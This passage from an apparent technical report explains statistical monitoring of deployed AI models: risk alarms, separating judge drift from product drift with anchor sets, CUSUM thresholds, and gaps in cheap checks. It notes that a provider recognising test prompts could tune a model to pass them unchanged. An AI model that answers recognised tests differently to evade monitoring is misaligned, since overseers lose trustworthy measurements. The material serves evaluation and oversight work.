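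*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to trigger an alarm. The alarm is raised when a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checks, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, which was 25% in most of the paper's experiments.

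In one experiment, a small model answered exam-style questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450.

The saving was modest, and for rare failures it depends heavily on false positives. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs. If 1% of runs fail and there are 15 unlabelled runs for every labelled one, the best weighting of that judge's scores would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 40%.

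Most of the delay in the experiment instead arises because Zhang and colleagues monitor the average since deployment, which, like any pooled total, reacts slowly to a sudden rise. To find out quickly whether the current version is worse, a tester would need to restart the average regularly or use the corrected estimates in a rule such as CUSUM.

### Has the model changed, or the judge?

The judge may be a model that another company updates without notice. If a new version wrongly flags 2% of safe runs instead of 1%, the measured failure rate rises by about a percentage point even though the tested model hasn't changed.

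Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two causes with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. The current judge scores a random anchor at regular intervals. Because the anchors and their human labels never change, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones can shift only if the judge changes. Li runs one e-process, an anytime-valid bet of the kind described earlier, on the product's scores and another on this gap.

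A change in the judge can set off both alarms, and the product alarm may come first. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of further items before attributing the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off during that wait, the rule attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and of text summaries, with 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five items. When the judge changed from one Gemini model to another, the anchor alarm detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, its scores fell, which made the product seem to get worse. With a 300-item wait, the rule attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries.

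Li also tried a rolling z-test, which compares recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. Li describes this as standard industry practice. Where nothing had changed, the test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams of chatbot answers and 67% of the streams of summaries, compared with about 3% for the e-process. This is the repeated-looks problem that Pocock described, with hundreds of looks instead of five.

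The experiments used quality scores, which carry more information per item than rare failures do. In a safety test, 200 anchors drawn at random from ordinary use might include only two real failures, too few to show that the judge has begun to miss them. The tester should therefore add many known failures. Detecting a rise in the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 2% would take over 1,000 checks on safe anchors, because it is as hard as detecting the same rise in a model's failure rate.

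The rule also misses a decline in the product if the judge gets worse at the same time. By design, it attributes the change to the judge, and the tester has to correct the judge before learning anything about the product.

### Using a cheap check to trigger a full round

These tools could support a two-stage plan, in which a cheap check runs continuously and triggers a full round when it detects a change. Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking for the first stage. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a new dangerous ability or a large change in refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and disclosure after a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

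Running a full round only after a change could save a lot of money. In the earlier example, weekly rounds of 1,061 items used the whole $100,000 budget. If an endpoint changes about 0.86 times a year, as in the field study, the same budget would usually pay for a 42,400-item round covering 20 categories after every change. Results for each category would be useful because a change can affect only one kind of request. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) found in exploratory tests on several model versions that targeted tests of risky areas could reveal declines that overall scores missed.

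The first stage needs a strict threshold if it runs often. An hourly check at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year, each followed by an unnecessary round. With a CUSUM, fewer checks lead to false alarms, so the tester can use a lower threshold. If the tester accepts a false alarm every 10,000 items instead of every 100,000, the CUSUM detects a rise from 1% to 2% after an average of about 670 items instead of 1,200. At 50 items a day, that is 13 days instead of 24, with an unnecessary round about every 200 days.

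But a cheap check can miss several kinds of dangerous change:

- **New uses.** The model's reply to "x" stays the same when people start asking for riskier things.
- **Changes outside the model.** A developer could weaken a filter that blocks harmful answers without affecting the probabilities of the first token.
- **Faults that need particular conditions.** A one-token request would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that began after an hour's idle time.
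- **Gradual changes.** The field study compared each day with the one before, so a rollout spread over two weeks might never produce a large enough jump. Comparing with a fixed baseline avoids this.
- **Changes to the app.** Of the seven developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample with both a chatbot and a programming interface, none says exactly which model version the chatbot uses. A check of the programming interface may therefore say nothing about the chatbot.

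Monitoring live traffic can help detect new uses. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when a safety filter's scores change. Its tests mostly compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the alarm indicates that the mix of prompts or their wording has changed, not that the filter has become less accurate.

Running occasional full rounds even when the cheap check raises no alarm limits how long a missed change can go unnoticed. Suppose the check catches 80% of harmful changes within a day, and the tester also runs a 1,061-item round every three months. If alarms trigger about one more round a year, this costs roughly $10,000, a tenth of the budget for weekly rounds. The average delay between a harmful change and the next full round would be ten days, compared with four under weekly testing, but it would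 be 46 days for changes the check misses. The 80% is a guess, because nobody has measured what share of *harmful* changes these checks catch.

The plan also assumes that the provider treats the tester like any other user. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who recognises the test prompts could tune a new version to answer them exactly as the old one did. They suggest that providers could instead run models on secure hardware that signs each reply with a proof of the exact weights and settings used to produce it. Testers could then detect any change without test prompts, but the provider would have to cooperate, and the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale does not yet exist. The hosting company Replicate already uses a simpler version, labelling each model version with a code calculated from its contents so that a tester can return to exactly the version tested before.
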